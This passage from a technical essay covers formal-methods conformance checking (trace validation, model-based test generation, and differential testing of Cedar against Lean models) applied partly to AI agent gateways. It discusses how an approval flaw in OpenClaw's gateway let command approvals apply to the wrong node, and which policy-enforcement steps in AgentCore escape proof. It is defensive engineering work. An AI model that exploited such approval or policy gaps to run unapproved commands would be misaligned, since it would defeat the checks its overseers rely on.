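The bound version adds the condition n = target. This matches the fix that OSV describes, in which OpenClaw stores the node's identifier with the approval request and refuses to run the command if the identifiers differ. With two nodes, the bound version has seven reachable states, and both invariants hold in all of them.

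Two nodes are also enough to find any violation of RightNode in this model, because a violation involves only the node in the request and the node that ran the command. For the bound version, an engineer can prove the invariant for any number of nodes by induction. The proof also needs the fact that the log stays empty until the phase is "used". Without it, the proof could not rule out a new request changing the target after a command had run.

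### How a green check could coexist with the flaw

OpenClaw had listed its approval models as green since 26 January, and versions with the flaw were in use after that date. Whether those models included the identity of a node is unknown. Several quite different models would have passed:

| What the model might have contained | Why the check passes | Premise that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
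| Approvals but no nodes | The model cannot express where a command runs | 1 | Add nodes and RightNode |
| Nodes and RightNode, but a bound of one node | There is no wrong node to use | 2 | Check with two nodes |
| Two nodes, but only UsedOnce | No invariant forbids the wrong node | 1 | Add RightNode |
| Two nodes, both invariants and the binding | The design is correct, but the code does not implement it | 3 | Correct the code |
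| A different way of sending commands to nodes | The model does not include the faulty path | 3 | Add the path |

The last possibility is that the original model described only one of two ways to reach a node. In the documentation, the approval claim originally concerned a command called `nodes.run`, but by May it concerned `exec` with the host set to a node. The advisory also concerns approvals for a node as host. The change matters only if these were two separate ways to reach a node, not if OpenClaw just renamed the command. The documentation lists the same checks under both names.

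A negative model would not necessarily have helped. An engineer could write one that makes the approval reusable by having Run leave the phase at "approved". TLC would then find a violation of UsedOnce after a request, an approval and two runs. The negative model would fail for the intended reason and the original would pass, but with only one node, neither could reveal that an approval works on the wrong node. OpenClaw paired its token check with a negative model, but the documentation does not specify the fault in it.

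The job that extracted constants would not have found the flaw either. It compared lists of tools, and the code could contain the right lists and still accept an approval on the wrong node.

Reading OpenClaw's token model as it stood before the fix would rule out most of these explanations. Its variables would show whether it represented nodes, its configuration file would show how many nodes TLC used, and its invariants would show whether "replay" included use on another node. If all of these were adequate, the code must not have matched the model, and finding the mismatch would have required comparing the two.

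## Checking recorded executions against the model

Trace validation compares recorded runs of the code with the model. It requires no proof about the code and works on existing programs.

### From a log to a search

Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe the method. It has four steps:

1. The engineer adds a logging statement wherever the code completes something that the model treats as a step. Good places are where the code sends or receives a message, takes or releases a lock, or writes to disk.
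2. The engineer runs the program, often with its existing tests, and merges the logs of all its processes into one sequence.
3. The engineer writes a trace specification, a second TLA+ module that reuses the model's steps but allows each one only if it matches the next log entry.
4. TLC searches for a behaviour of the model that accounts for every entry.

For the gateway model with its sets P, A and R, the trace specification needs one more variable, `line`, which starts at 1 and counts through the log. Its version of Run could look like this:

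```
TraceRun ==
  /\ line <= Len(Log)
  /\ Log[line].event = "run"
  /\ Run(Log[line].command)
  /\ line' = line + 1
```

Suppose the log contains a request for command c, an approval of c and a run of c. TLC matches the entries in order and accepts the trace. If a maintenance route skips the approval, the log contains only the request and the run. A is still empty after the request, so Run(c) is impossible. TLC cannot match the run entry and rejects the trace.

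When TLC rejects a recorded execution, it gives no counterexample, because no single behaviour of the model can show why none of them match. TLC can instead report the longest partial match, and the engineer compares its last state with the log entry that did not fit. The cause may be a bug in the code, a mistake in the model or a badly placed logging statement.

In one of Cirstea and colleagues' examples, a coordinator may commit a transaction only after every participant has reported that it is ready. The programmer had the coordinator count the reports instead of recording who sent them. If a participant timed out and sent its report again, the coordinator counted it twice and could commit too early. Trace validation reliably detected this error.

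Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues (2024) report in *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* that the method found differences between model and code in all seven systems they tried, though the bug in one was deliberate. In another system, a division that rounded down instead of up let a server win an election without a majority.

### Missing values

A log rarely records every variable in the model. A value may be too large to write out, or encrypted, or unknown at that point in the code. TLC can fill the gaps by trying every value that the model allows, but this makes the search larger. Cirstea and colleagues measured the effect on a trace of 90 events from the transaction program with 16 participants:

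| What the log recorded | States explored, breadth-first | States explored, depth-first |
|---|---|---|
| Variables, events and their arguments | 91 | 91 |
| Events and their arguments | 205,000 | 107 |
| Variables only | Unfinished after an hour | 270 |
| Event names only | Unfinished after an hour | 557,000 |

Breadth-first search, TLC's default, extends all the partial matches together. Depth-first search follows one candidate until it fails before trying another, so it can stop at the first complete match. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues report in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) that on a trace from Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), depth-first search took less than a second and breadth-first search about an hour. This advantage depends on a match existing, because TLC has to rule out every candidate to reject a trace, whichever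 search order it uses.

Filling gaps can also make TLC accept a faulty run. Suppose the gateway's log records P and R, but neither A nor the names of events. A faulty gateway logs a request, then a lookup that finds no approval, and then runs the command anyway. The lookup entry shows no change in P or R. Approve(c) changes only A, so it fits that entry, and TLC accepts the trace although nobody approved the command. To check an approval rule, the engineer therefore has to log approvals.

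Sparse logs still have their uses. With nothing but event names, TLC found the double-counting bug in less than a minute.

### Steps of different sizes

Code and model often divide the same work into different steps. In the published model of Raft, the algorithm for keeping replicas in agreement, a server records a new leader's term in one step and accepts the leader's log entries in another. CCF's code does both when it receives a single message. The engineer can fix the mismatch by composing the two steps. The composition A · B allows a move from state s to state t if, for some state u, A allows the move from s to u and B allows the move from u to t. The trace specification then allows the composed step for that one kind of event, which also documents that the code combines the two steps.

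In the opposite case, the code logs several events for a single step of the model, and the engineer treats the extra entries as stuttering steps or stops logging them. Cirstea and colleagues did this for a program that passes a token around a group of computers to detect when they have finished their work. In the model, the token moves from one computer to the next in a single step, but in the program one computer sends it and the next receives it later. After they stopped logging the receipt and dealt with some other mismatches, the traces showed a real error in which the computers kept passing the token after the work was over. Thousands of traces have passed since they fixed it.

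Both repairs can hide faults if the engineer applies them too freely. Treating the token's transfer as instantaneous leaves out anything that could happen on the way. ZooKeeper lost data when a server crashed between two updates that its model combined into one step, and a log from a test without such a crash would not have revealed the problem. Composition can hide a fault if the engineer lets TLC insert an unlogged approval before any run, because the trace from the maintenance route then passes.

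### Putting events in order

When a system runs on several machines, their clocks differ slightly. Suppose the gateway logs an approval at 5 milliseconds past noon, and a node whose clock is behind logs the resulting run at 3 milliseconds past. If the engineer sorts the entries by time, the run comes before the approval and TLC rejects a correct execution.

Vector clocks avoid this. Each process keeps a count for every process, adds one to its own count at each event, and attaches all the counts to the messages it sends. When a process receives a message, it raises any of its counts that are lower than the attached ones to match them. One event came before another if none of its counts is higher and at least one is lower. An approval with counts (3, 0) precedes a run with counts (3, 1), whatever the wall clocks show. If each event has at least one count higher than the other's, neither could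 have influenced the other, and TLC may check them in either order.

The messages have to carry the counts, so the programmers must change the message format. Running every process in a test against one clock takes less work.

### MongoDB's attempt

*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes how engineers at the database company MongoDB tried trace validation on their main product. They hoped to check traces from all their tests against all their TLA+ models as the code changed. They began with a 345-line model of how servers learn which writes a majority of them have stored. The model described each server by four values: whether it was the leader, the election term, the newest write it knew to be safe, and its log of operations.

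Recording those four values together was the hardest part. The server has hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and many threads run in it at once. Each trace entry had to describe the server after a change but before any other server could see that change. Reading the log of operations required taking several locks in a fixed order, and the code that made the change sometimes already held a later lock in that order. Taking the earlier lock at that point risked a deadlock, and releasing the later one first could expose the change before it was recorded. Solving this took about a month. With tracing switched on, 120 of the 423 handwritten tests failed.

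The traces then failed to match the model. In a randomised test that recorded more than 2,600 events, the first violation came after four steps, and the remaining events were not checked. The cause was a real bug in which the server counted new members towards a majority while they were still copying their data. The team already knew about the bug and had deliberately modelled the correct behaviour.

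Other mismatches came from simplifications in the model. For example, the model never had two leaders at once, but the real system briefly can. Davis and colleagues avoided some mismatches by changing the tests and others by changing the model. Sometimes they used a script to alter the traces, which worried them because a mistake in the script could hide a mistake in the server. By the end, they had added or changed 252 lines of the model. Its reachable states had increased from 42,034 to 371,368, and the time to check it had increased from 2 seconds to 14 minutes.

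After ten weeks, the team had checked traces from five handwritten tests and one randomised test, and one of the handwritten tests had passed. They stopped because the next model would have taken nearly as much work. It had different variables, so they could have reused little of the logging code or the script. A parallel project, which generated tests from a model of another MongoDB product, succeeded.

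Looking back on the failure in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, Davis (2025) now thinks the team should have made the model match the code at the start and dealt with each discrepancy as it appeared. He would also model events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, instead of the internal state of a multithreaded program. In 2020 the team knew it could log some of the variables and let a tool infer the rest, but feared that this would miss bugs. Davis still considers trace validation worthwhile and credits the CCF team with achieving what his own had attempted.

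### The Confidential Consortium Framework

CCF is a platform for services whose users do not have to trust the people who operate the machines. It runs in trusted execution environments on several nodes, each of which keeps a copy of the same ledger.

CCF's documented connection to AI is indirect. Some AI developers use Azure confidential ledger, which Microsoft builds on CCF. Microsoft's *BeeKeeperAI delivers the secure future of AI development with Azure Confidential Ledger* (2023), a marketing customer story, describes a platform that lets developers train and test algorithms on medical data they cannot see. The ledger records which version of an algorithm ran on which data set, so that a regulator can check the results. If the nodes lost a committed entry or held different versions of it, that record would be unreliable. Microsoft lists confidential inference with the speech-recognition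 model Whisper as a separate service, and the listing does not mention CCF, so the results below are not evidence about that service.

When Howard and colleagues wrote their paper, CCF had 63,000 lines of C++, and its programmers were merging an average of 16 changes a week. About 2,200 of those lines were the consensus code, which the nodes use to agree on the ledger. This code was based on Raft, but the team had modified it so much that Raft's proofs no longer covered it.

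The consensus model is about 1,100 lines of TLA+, with 17 kinds of step and 13 variables. Twelve of the variables describe the nodes, and the other holds the messages in transit. The main safety properties are that the committed parts of any two nodes' logs never conflict and that no node removes anything from its committed log, and the team also checked 27 others. The model checker TLC explored about a million states a minute and about 100 million in total, orders of magnitude more than the code's tests reached.

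Exhaustive checking was still too slow to run on every change except under very tight bounds, so the team relied on random simulation for a fixed time. They made failures less likely so that the simulated system would get further. They also tried letting a learning algorithm choose the likelihoods, but it did no better than the values the team had chosen.

Trace validation began in spring 2023. The team already had a test program that ran the consensus code with stand-ins for the rest of the system. It controlled the order of events and could delay, reorder or drop messages. The team gave the program a single clock and added 15 logging statements, which recorded the length of each node's log instead of its contents. These changes took about a day.

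Getting most of the traces to pass took about two engineer-months, spread over four months. Much of that time went into adding features to TLC, such as depth-first search, and into working out whether the code or the model was wrong. Writing the trace specification was a minor task, at about 400 lines. The consensus model changed 107 times during this work. A second, much simpler model of what clients can observe took about one engineer-week to connect to the code.

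CCF avoided MongoDB's worst difficulty because its test program isolated one component and fixed the order of events, an approach Davis and colleagues said in 2020 that they had not explored. Another reason for MongoDB's trouble, according to Howard and colleagues, is that its engineers did not compose steps or let TLC infer missing values. TLC did not yet support composition in 2020, so better tools account for part of the difference.

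The work on CCF found six serious bugs in the consensus protocol:

| Bug | What could go wrong | How the team found it |
|---|---|---|
| The code pooled votes from the old and new sets of nodes | Two leaders in one term | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking on 128 processor cores |
| A leader could commit an entry from an earlier term on the strength of its copies alone | Loss of a committed entry | Comparing the code with the model |
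| A negative acknowledgement could advance the commit index | The leader commits an entry too early | Trace validation, then simulation |
| A follower could roll back committed entries | Loss of a committed entry | Trace validation of existing tests |
| An acknowledgement could cover entries that the follower had not compared with the leader's | The leader overestimates how far their logs agree | Trace validation while repairing the previous bug |
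| A retiring node could stop too early | The network never makes progress again | More realistic tests and model, then simulation |

The team fixed all six before they caused any known harm. The vote-counting bug had stayed harmless because operators happened to add and remove nodes one at a time.

The rollback bug is strong evidence for checking whole traces. Existing tests had already triggered it but passed because their assertions were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares the code with the model at every logged event, not only at the points a test author chose to check. When the team reproduced this bug, it appeared only after 305 events.

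### Two bugs in the commit index

A CCF leader keeps a match index for each follower, which is the last position up to which the follower's log is confirmed to agree with the leader's. When enough nodes match up to a given entry, the leader moves its commit index to that entry, and the entry becomes permanent. If a follower cannot add the entries it receives because its log differs from the leader's, it replies with a negative acknowledgement.

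In the model, a negative acknowledgement left the match index unchanged, but the traces showed that the code could lower it. Howard and colleagues changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation then found a run of 34 states that violated one of the main safety properties, even though a lower match index would seem only to delay a commitment.

The programmers had reused the match index in an optimisation that finds where two logs diverge. As a result, a refusal from a follower could move the leader's commit index forward. The team turned the run into a 150-line test, which confirmed the bug in the C++ code. They also noticed that the original description of Raft implies that a match index can decrease only after an election. When they added this to the model as a property, TLC found a shorter run that violated it.

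Finding this bug required both techniques. As with ZooKeeper, the original model could not produce the faulty run. The traces showed only that a number had decreased, and searching the corrected model revealed why that mattered.

The other bug was a missing condition. In Raft, a leader may not commit an entry from an earlier term just because a majority of servers have a copy. A standard example with five servers shows the danger:

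1. Server 1 leads term 2. It copies entry X to server 2 and crashes.
2. Server 5 wins term 3 with votes from servers 3 and 4. It writes a different entry, Y, at the same position and crashes before copying it.
3. Server 1 returns, wins term 4 and copies X to server 3. Three of the five servers now have X.
4. Server 1 commits X and crashes. Server 5 can win the next election, because servers vote for a candidate whose last entry has a later term than their own, and Y is from term 3. It then replaces X with Y.

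A Raft leader avoids this by counting copies only of entries from its own term. Once it commits one of these entries, all earlier entries are safe too. CCF's code lacked this restriction, which the team noticed while working out how to make the code and model agree.

The team's first fix was unsafe. CCF leaders regularly add a signature covering all earlier entries to the ledger, and an entry is committed only once a later signature is committed. Each node therefore keeps a list of the signatures up to which it could commit. The fix emptied this list whenever a node became leader, to stop it from committing on the basis of old signatures. The team merged the fix after it passed every existing test and the ones they had amended for the bug.

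The fix broke an unwritten rule that the list contains every signature. Nobody noticed for several months, until the team had to represent the list accurately in the model for trace validation. Simulation then found a safety violation. The team checked the second fix with TLC as well as with tests. Howard and colleagues say it was by chance that the first fix never caused an incident in production.

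### Keeping CCF's model and code together

Before trace validation, different people worked on CCF's model and its code, and they understood the protocol differently. Howard and colleagues admit that they corrected safety violations that existed only in the model, while the code contained bugs that model checking could not reveal. During that time, passing model checks applied to a protocol that differed from the one in production.

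Once the model and the code agreed, the team began designing changes in the model first and added trace validation to the automated checks that run as CCF changes. This is a much stronger defence against drift than OpenClaw's deleted job, which compared lists of constants. If a programmer changes how the consensus code behaves without updating the model, the next trace that includes the new behaviour should fail validation. But trace validation won't detect the change if no test exercises the new behaviour, because no trace will include it.

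When a recorded execution doesn't match the model, someone must also work out why. Chamayou and colleagues say that trace validation requires expertise in TLA+. A formal-methods specialist diagnosed the bug with negative acknowledgements, but CCF's own engineers, who had learned TLA+, diagnosed the rollback bug.

### Automating the mapping

In all these projects, people decided by hand which log entry corresponds to which step. *TraceLinking Implementations with Their Verified Designs* (Hackett and Beschastnikh, 2025) presents TraceLink, a tool that automates this matching. It works with PGo, a compiler that turns one source text into both a TLA+ model and a Go program. Since PGo generates both, TraceLink can add the logging and write the trace specification automatically.

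Trace validation is still useful when a compiler generates the program from the model, because the program also depends on the compiler, handwritten libraries and the model's assumptions about the network. TraceLink found nine bugs in and around three small systems. Two were in its own logging. In most of the others, the model described the environment incorrectly, for instance by assuming that a server can always tell whether another has failed. Correcting the models did not change the results of model checking, so none of these errors had caused it to miss a violation.

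The remaining bug was in PGo itself, which swapped the two arguments of an operator that combines tables of values. The model also had the arguments in the wrong order, so the two errors cancelled out and the compiled program worked and passed its tests. TraceLink detected the bug because the program and the model gave different results. It could not detect two errors that cancelled out within the program and left a correct trace.

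The largest trace had about 100,000 events. Logging slowed the programs by a median of 23%. For one system with three servers, validating a trace of about 20,000 steps took five and a half minutes, while TLC took 9 seconds to follow a path of the same length through the model alone.

TraceLink only works on systems written for PGo, so it can't check an existing TypeScript gateway. When Hackett and Beschastnikh asked Cirstea and colleagues to validate a small lock service by hand, the work took two hours and exposed one of the same bugs. Automation therefore saves little time at first on small programs, but it saves more as the program changes because nobody has to rewrite the mapping.

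### Logs from production

CCF's programmers leave trace logging out of production builds, so their traces come only from tests. Amazon's PObserve, the log-comparison tool that Brooker and Desai describe, can also check logs from systems in production. Its specifications are written in P, a language for modelling systems as state machines that exchange messages.

Production logs record how the code behaves under its real configuration and load, including combinations of events that no tester thought of. They are therefore evidence about premise 5 as well as premise 3. For example, if an operator had switched approvals off, the log would show commands running without them.

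They are also harder to use. Operators often delete old logs to save space, but TraceLink cannot check a log whose beginning is missing, because it must start from the system's initial state. An agent gateway's log may contain private commands and messages, and an attacker who controls the gateway may be able to alter it. Checking the log afterwards also cannot prevent an unsafe command from running. Cirstea and colleagues suggest checking each step as it happens and blocking unsafe ones, but leave this to future work.

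### What accepted traces establish

Conformance covers every behaviour of the code, but each trace records only one. Let M again be the set of behaviours the model permits, and let T be the set of behaviours that fit the log, including every way of filling in the missing values. TLC checks only that

T ∩ M ≠ ∅

so at least one behaviour that fits the log is one the model permits. If the log is complete, this shows that the recorded run conforms. A thousand accepted traces show the same for a thousand runs, and the code can usually produce infinitely many others. One rejected trace is enough to refute conformance, provided the logging and the mapping are right.

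A given trace may not show a known difference between the code and the model. Hackett and Beschastnikh reintroduced the bugs they had found and validated traces from their key-value store. With one server, TraceLink's simplest search detected a bug in a third of its runs. With three servers and simulated failures, it detected one in 87%. Tests that provoke failures therefore produce better evidence than the same number of tests that don't.

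A trace is also finite. If a gateway freezes after its first approval, TLC still accepts its log, because the log matches the start of a behaviour the model allows.

The result also depends on how strict the model is. A model that permits every step accepts every trace. If an engineer loosens Run as in the gateway's negative model, so that it requires only a request, all the traces that passed before still pass, and so does the one from the maintenance route. Only a check of the invariant R ⊆ A would expose the mistake. Trace validation can therefore reveal that a model is too strict, but finding one that is too loose takes model checking with an invariant that covers the loosened part.

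An engineer can test the trace specification by corrupting a valid log, for example by deleting the approval entry from the gateway's log. If TLC still accepts the log, the check is too lenient to show that the gateway follows the approval rule.

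## Generating tests from the model and comparing outputs

Trace validation checks whether a run of the code matches a behaviour of the model. An engineer can also start with a behaviour of the model and make the code follow it. The model supplies the expected result at every step, so nobody has to write it by hand. *Sedeve-Kit, a Specification-Driven Development Framework for Building Distributed Systems* (2025) proposes generating the tests before writing the code.

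For example, the atomic version of the pairing store has two complete behaviours when K = 1 and N = 2, because either requester can ask first and take the only place. A program can turn each behaviour into a test that sends the requests in that behaviour's order and compares the real store with the model's after each request.

### MongoDB's Mobile SDK

While two MongoDB engineers struggled with trace validation on the company's server, a third generated tests for the Mobile SDK, a database for mobile devices. A phone can edit its data offline, and the phones and a central server later merge everyone's edits. Suppose a list contains 1, 2 and 3. One phone changes the third element to 4 while another deletes the second element. The second phone must apply the first phone's edit to position two, because its list is now shorter. Both phones should end with 1 and 4.

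The phones and the server had shared one C++ implementation of the merge rules, but the company was rewriting the server in Go. If the two programs merged any pair of edits differently, devices would end up with different data. The engineer translated the 21 most complicated rules, about 1,000 lines of C++, into TLA+. TLC crashed while merging a swap of two elements with a move of one. Davis and colleagues report that the merge never finished, and that the C++ code had the same bug, which extensive randomised testing had missed. Model checking exposed this bug, the only product bug the study reports, before the engineer had generated any tests. The team left the swap operation out of the new server.

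The engineer next had TLC write out every state reachable when three clients each make one edit to a list of three elements. Davis's retrospective for MongoDB (2025) reports 30,184 states and 4,913 complete behaviours, and each behaviour became a test. The number of behaviours is 17³, and a three-element list allows 17 edits if one counts positions and ignores values: three replacements, four insertions, six moves, three deletions and clearing the list. The tests therefore seem to include every combination of edits within the bounds.

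All of them passed, and they reached more of the merge code than the existing tests:

| Tests | Branches of the code reached, out of 86 |
|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 |
| About 8 million random executions | 79 |
| 4,913 generated tests | 86 |

The model and the test generator took one engineer four weeks. Davis and colleagues say the approach worked because the merge rules were a self-contained function with defined inputs and outputs, and the engineer had copied the model from them almost line by line. But in MongoDB's server, a new leader can take over at any moment. Forcing the server through a chosen sequence would have required a lot of test code and changed its behaviour so much that the results would have been doubtful.

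Because the engineer copied the model from the C++ code, a mistake in the original rules would appear in both, as the endless merge did, and comparing their outputs would not reveal it. The invariant could also miss such a mistake, since it required only that everyone end with the same list, and rules that always emptied the list would satisfy it. The tests are better evidence about the Go server, because the engineer did not copy the model from its code.

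### Testing an assumption about storage

MongoDB later used test generation on WiredTiger, the storage engine of its main database. MongoDB's engineers had modelled transactions that span several machines, and the model relied on assumptions about how WiredTiger behaves on each machine. They put those assumptions into a separate TLA+ module and generated tests from it to check WiredTiger.

MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes the procedure, which the team first published in 2025. A modified version of TLC generates the module's complete state graph for two keys and two transactions. A graph with loops contains infinitely many paths, so a program selects a finite set that covers the graph and turns each path into a sequence of calls to WiredTiger. The 87,143 tests take about 40 minutes to generate and run.

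MongoDB mentions no bugs found by these tests. They are still useful because they check an assumption of the transaction model that would otherwise go untested. But the module covers only part of WiredTiger's interface, and the tests would miss a fault that takes three transactions to trigger.

### Controlling messages and timing

In a distributed system, a test has to control when each server acts and when each message arrives. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Model Checking Guided Testing for Distributed Systems*, present Mocket, a tool that does this for Java programs:

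1. The engineer marks which variables and pieces of code correspond to the model's variables and steps.
2. TLC generates the state graph, and Mocket chooses paths through it that together include as many of its steps as possible.
3. Mocket starts a fresh group of servers for each path. When a server reaches a marked piece of code, Mocket holds it there until the path calls for that step.
4. Where the path includes a fault, Mocket kills or restarts a server, or drops or duplicates a message.
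5. After each step, Mocket compares the marked variables with the model's state. It reports a mismatch if they differ, if an expected step never happens, or if an unexpected one is still waiting at the end.

If two steps lead to the same state in either order, Mocket tests only one order. For ZooKeeper, this reduced the number of paths from 342,770 to 44,361. Each path took about ten seconds to test, so testing them all took 123 hours.

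Wang and colleagues used Mocket to test ZooKeeper and two implementations of Raft, and found seven bugs in the code. Three were new, all in the Raft implementation Xraft. In one, a server seeking election counted its votes without recording who had sent them, so a duplicated message could make it leader without a majority. Mocket found this bug in a minute, on a path of six steps. The coordinator in the transaction program that Cirstea and colleagues checked had the same flaw. In another Xraft bug, a server did not keep a record of its vote after restarting, so it could vote for a second candidate. Mocket took 29 hours to find the bug with the longest path, which had 51 steps. ZooKeeper's developers already knew about that bug.

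Two further mismatches came from Raft's official TLA+ model. In one, the model lets a server update its election term in a separate step, whereas real programs do this while handling a message. Wang and colleagues called this a bug in the model and fixed it. CCF's engineers had dealt with a similar mismatch by composing the two steps. Both responses are reasonable, since a model can correctly describe what the protocol guarantees and still be poorly suited to driving tests of the code.

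Mocket's shortcuts can hide bugs. Two steps that commute in the model may not commute in the code, for instance if both use a buffer that the model leaves out, and Mocket might never try the order that fails. Tests that cover every step also leave out most possible sequences of steps.

Starting real servers for every path is slow, so the tool SandTable does most of its searching in the model. *SandTable* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that this search checked up to a billion distinct states in one day on one machine, and was 114 to 2,989 times faster than exploring states by running the code. To check that the model is accurate, the tool samples the model's behaviours and makes the real program follow them by taking over its calls to the operating system, so it is not tied to one programming language. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this method cannot control the order in which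 threads run inside one server. It would therefore probably miss bugs like the one they found in ZooKeeper, where a follower acknowledged transactions that another thread had not yet written to disk.

### Cedar: a model that runs beside the code

Some security code keeps no state between calls and computes its answer only from its input. An engineer can give the same input to the model and the code and compare their answers, without controlling any timing. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how AWS did this for its authorisation language.

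Each Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests. The evaluator checks whether each policy applies to a request, and the authoriser allows the request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does.

Cedar ignores a policy that causes an error during evaluation, so a mistake in a policy can allow an action the policy was meant to forbid. Suppose one policy permits an agent to send any file, and another forbids sending files marked confidential. If someone misspells the confidentiality attribute in the second policy, evaluating it causes an error, Cedar ignores it, and the agent can send confidential files. A third component, the validator, is meant to catch such mistakes before evaluation by checking policies against a schema that lists the valid attributes.

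The team modelled these components in Lean, a programming language in which engineers can also write proofs for a computer to check. The model is executable and much shorter than the production code. The table counts lines and leaves out some shared Lean code for sets and maps:

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production code in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator and authoriser | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
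| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser, which reads the text of policies | None | None | 4,114 |

The proofs show that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, that Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and that the order of policies doesn't matter. They also show that a policy the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as the one from the misspelt attribute, provided the data and requests fit the schema. The proofs have no bounds, unlike a TLC run, so they fully establish premise 2 for these properties.

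For premise 3, the team relies on differential random testing. A program generates random policies, data and requests, gives them to both the Lean model and the Rust code, and reports any disagreement. Most of these tests run on millions of inputs in a daily six-hour session. The Lean authoriser is fast enough for this: its median time is 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust version.

Generating policies and data independently would produce mostly policies that refer to users or attributes that don't exist, so the tests would mostly exercise error handling. One generator avoids this by creating a schema first, then data that fits it, and then policies and requests that use the data. But 35.5% of the conditions it generated in a typical run were just "true" or "false". The team added another generator that reduced this to 9.7%.

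The team counted the bugs that each method found:

| Method | Bugs | Where they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 | Validator |
| Comparing the Rust code with the Lean model | 10 | 6 in tests of the authoriser, 4 in tests of the validator |
| Testing properties of the Rust code directly | 11 | 8 in tests of the parser and formatter, 3 in tests of the validator |

The direct tests mostly covered parts that had no model. For example, they checked that a policy was unchanged after being written out as text and read back in.

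Some of the disagreements between the Rust code and the Lean model concerned network addresses. The Rust code accepted numbers in base eight, where 010 means 8, and the Lean model did not. In another case, the model wrongly rejected a valid address. The two versions also measured the length of text in different units. The team removed the length feature because it confused users more than it helped them.

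Proofs and tests found different kinds of error, so the totals don't show that comparison is the better method. One of the four bugs found through proof made the validator run forever on certain inputs. The team discovered it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes, and random tests had almost no chance of producing such an input. But a proof about the Lean model could never have revealed that the Rust code read addresses differently.

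Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. Perhaps the most serious was in the Rust evaluator, which implemented the operator `in` incorrectly. Policies use `in` to check whether a user belongs to a group, such as interns. The generators had not produced an input that exposed the mistake, and the proofs did not cover the Rust code. Other bugs involved malformed policies, which were never generated, and functions that the tests never called.

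To catch drift early, the team saves some of the random inputs and runs them in its routine automated tests. These tests have caught errors in new features before the daily session would have. If a programmer changes how the Rust code decides some request and forgets to update the model, their outputs will differ as soon as a test includes such a request.

Engineers at Amazon had already used this method on ShardStore, a storage node in the company's S3 service. According to Disselkoen and colleagues, the team wrote a simple reference model in Rust and used a model checker to establish properties of it. What a storage node returns for a read depends on earlier writes, so a useful test has to compare whole sequences of reads and writes. A model in an ordinary programming language is probably easier for programmers to maintain than one in Lean, but it lacks Lean's support for proofs.

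### What the Cedar proofs cover in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore's gateway relies on Cedar when it checks an agent's tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of this service on 3 March 2026. The proofs apply to only some of the steps from writing a rule to enforcing it:

| Step | Do the Lean proofs cover it? |
|---|---|
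| A language model translates a rule from English into Cedar | No |
| The validator compares the policy with a schema | Yes, in the model |
| The gateway turns a tool call and the user's identity token into a Cedar request | No |
| The evaluator and authoriser reach a decision | Yes, in the model |
| The gateway blocks or forwards the call | No |

For the two steps marked "yes", random testing extends the evidence from the model to the Rust code. That evidence applies to AgentCore only if the service runs that code. Disselkoen and colleagues did not model the other steps. If the gateway attached the wrong user's identity to a request, for instance, Cedar could apply every policy correctly and still authorise the wrong person. The owner must also attach the policies in AWS's "ENFORCE" mode, in which the gateway acts on Cedar's decisions.

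The translation from English has other safeguards. The service checks each proposed policy against the tool descriptions and looks for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. According to AWS, when the owner attaches policies to a gateway, a tool called Cedar Analysis examines the whole set for conflicts and redundant rules.

These checks cannot establish that a rule matches its author's intent. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which a user named John may issue refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so Cedar would deny a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless, but it violates premise 1, and no proof about Cedar could detect it.

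An engineer could find this mistake by writing the intended rule as a second policy and comparing the two. Cedar's compiler translates policies into logical formulas, and a solver can use these to search for a request that one policy allows and the other denies. *Cedar* (2024), the paper that introduced the language, describes this compiler as verified, though Disselkoen and colleagues were still writing its Lean model.

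A policy can also depend on another program's output. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* demonstrates a gateway that sends requests to a separate service, which scores them for violent content. Cedar compares the score with a threshold set in the policy. If the score is wrong, Cedar can compare it correctly and still allow a harmful request.

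### Which mismatches each method can find

Let C again be the set of behaviours the code can produce, and M the set the model permits. Ignoring the mapping f, conformance requires C ⊆ M, and trace validation checks for code behaviours outside M. Test generation checks for behaviours in M that the code cannot produce, which would show that M ⊄ C.

A gateway that refuses every command passes trace validation but fails any generated test that requires an approved command to run. A gateway that handles approved commands properly but sometimes runs unapproved ones can pass every generated test, but trace validation rejects the first log that records an unapproved run. Premise 3 requires C ⊆ M, so test generation on its own addresses the direction that matters less for security, M ⊆ C.

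The distinction disappears when the model and the code each give only one answer to every input. If their answers to an input agree, neither can do anything on that input that the other can't, so the tests of Cedar and the Mobile SDK are strong evidence for the inputs they tried. Mocket comes closer to this with distributed systems by fixing the order of events and reporting unexpected steps.

Engineers judge how thorough their tests are by measuring coverage, but tests can fully cover both the model and the code and still miss a difference between them. In the pairing example, the two generated tests take every step in the atomic model's state graph. Suppose the real store checks for room and writes the request in separate steps, so two requests can race. The tests also run every branch of this code, since each test has one request that succeeds and one that fails. Coverage is 100% by both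 measures, but both tests pass despite the race because they never send two requests at once.

To find the race, the engineer needs a model with separate steps for checking and writing, such as the repaired version in which a successful check reserves a place. In one of this model's behaviours, the second requester checks after the first has checked but before the first has written, and the model's store rejects the second request. A tool like Mocket can pause the code at the same point, where the real store's check would pass for both requests.

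Model coverage can also guide random testing. *Model-guided Fuzzing of Distributed Systems* (2024) presents a tool that tracks which parts of a TLA+ model each test reaches and uses this information to direct the search for new tests. The tool achieved better coverage than purely random testing.

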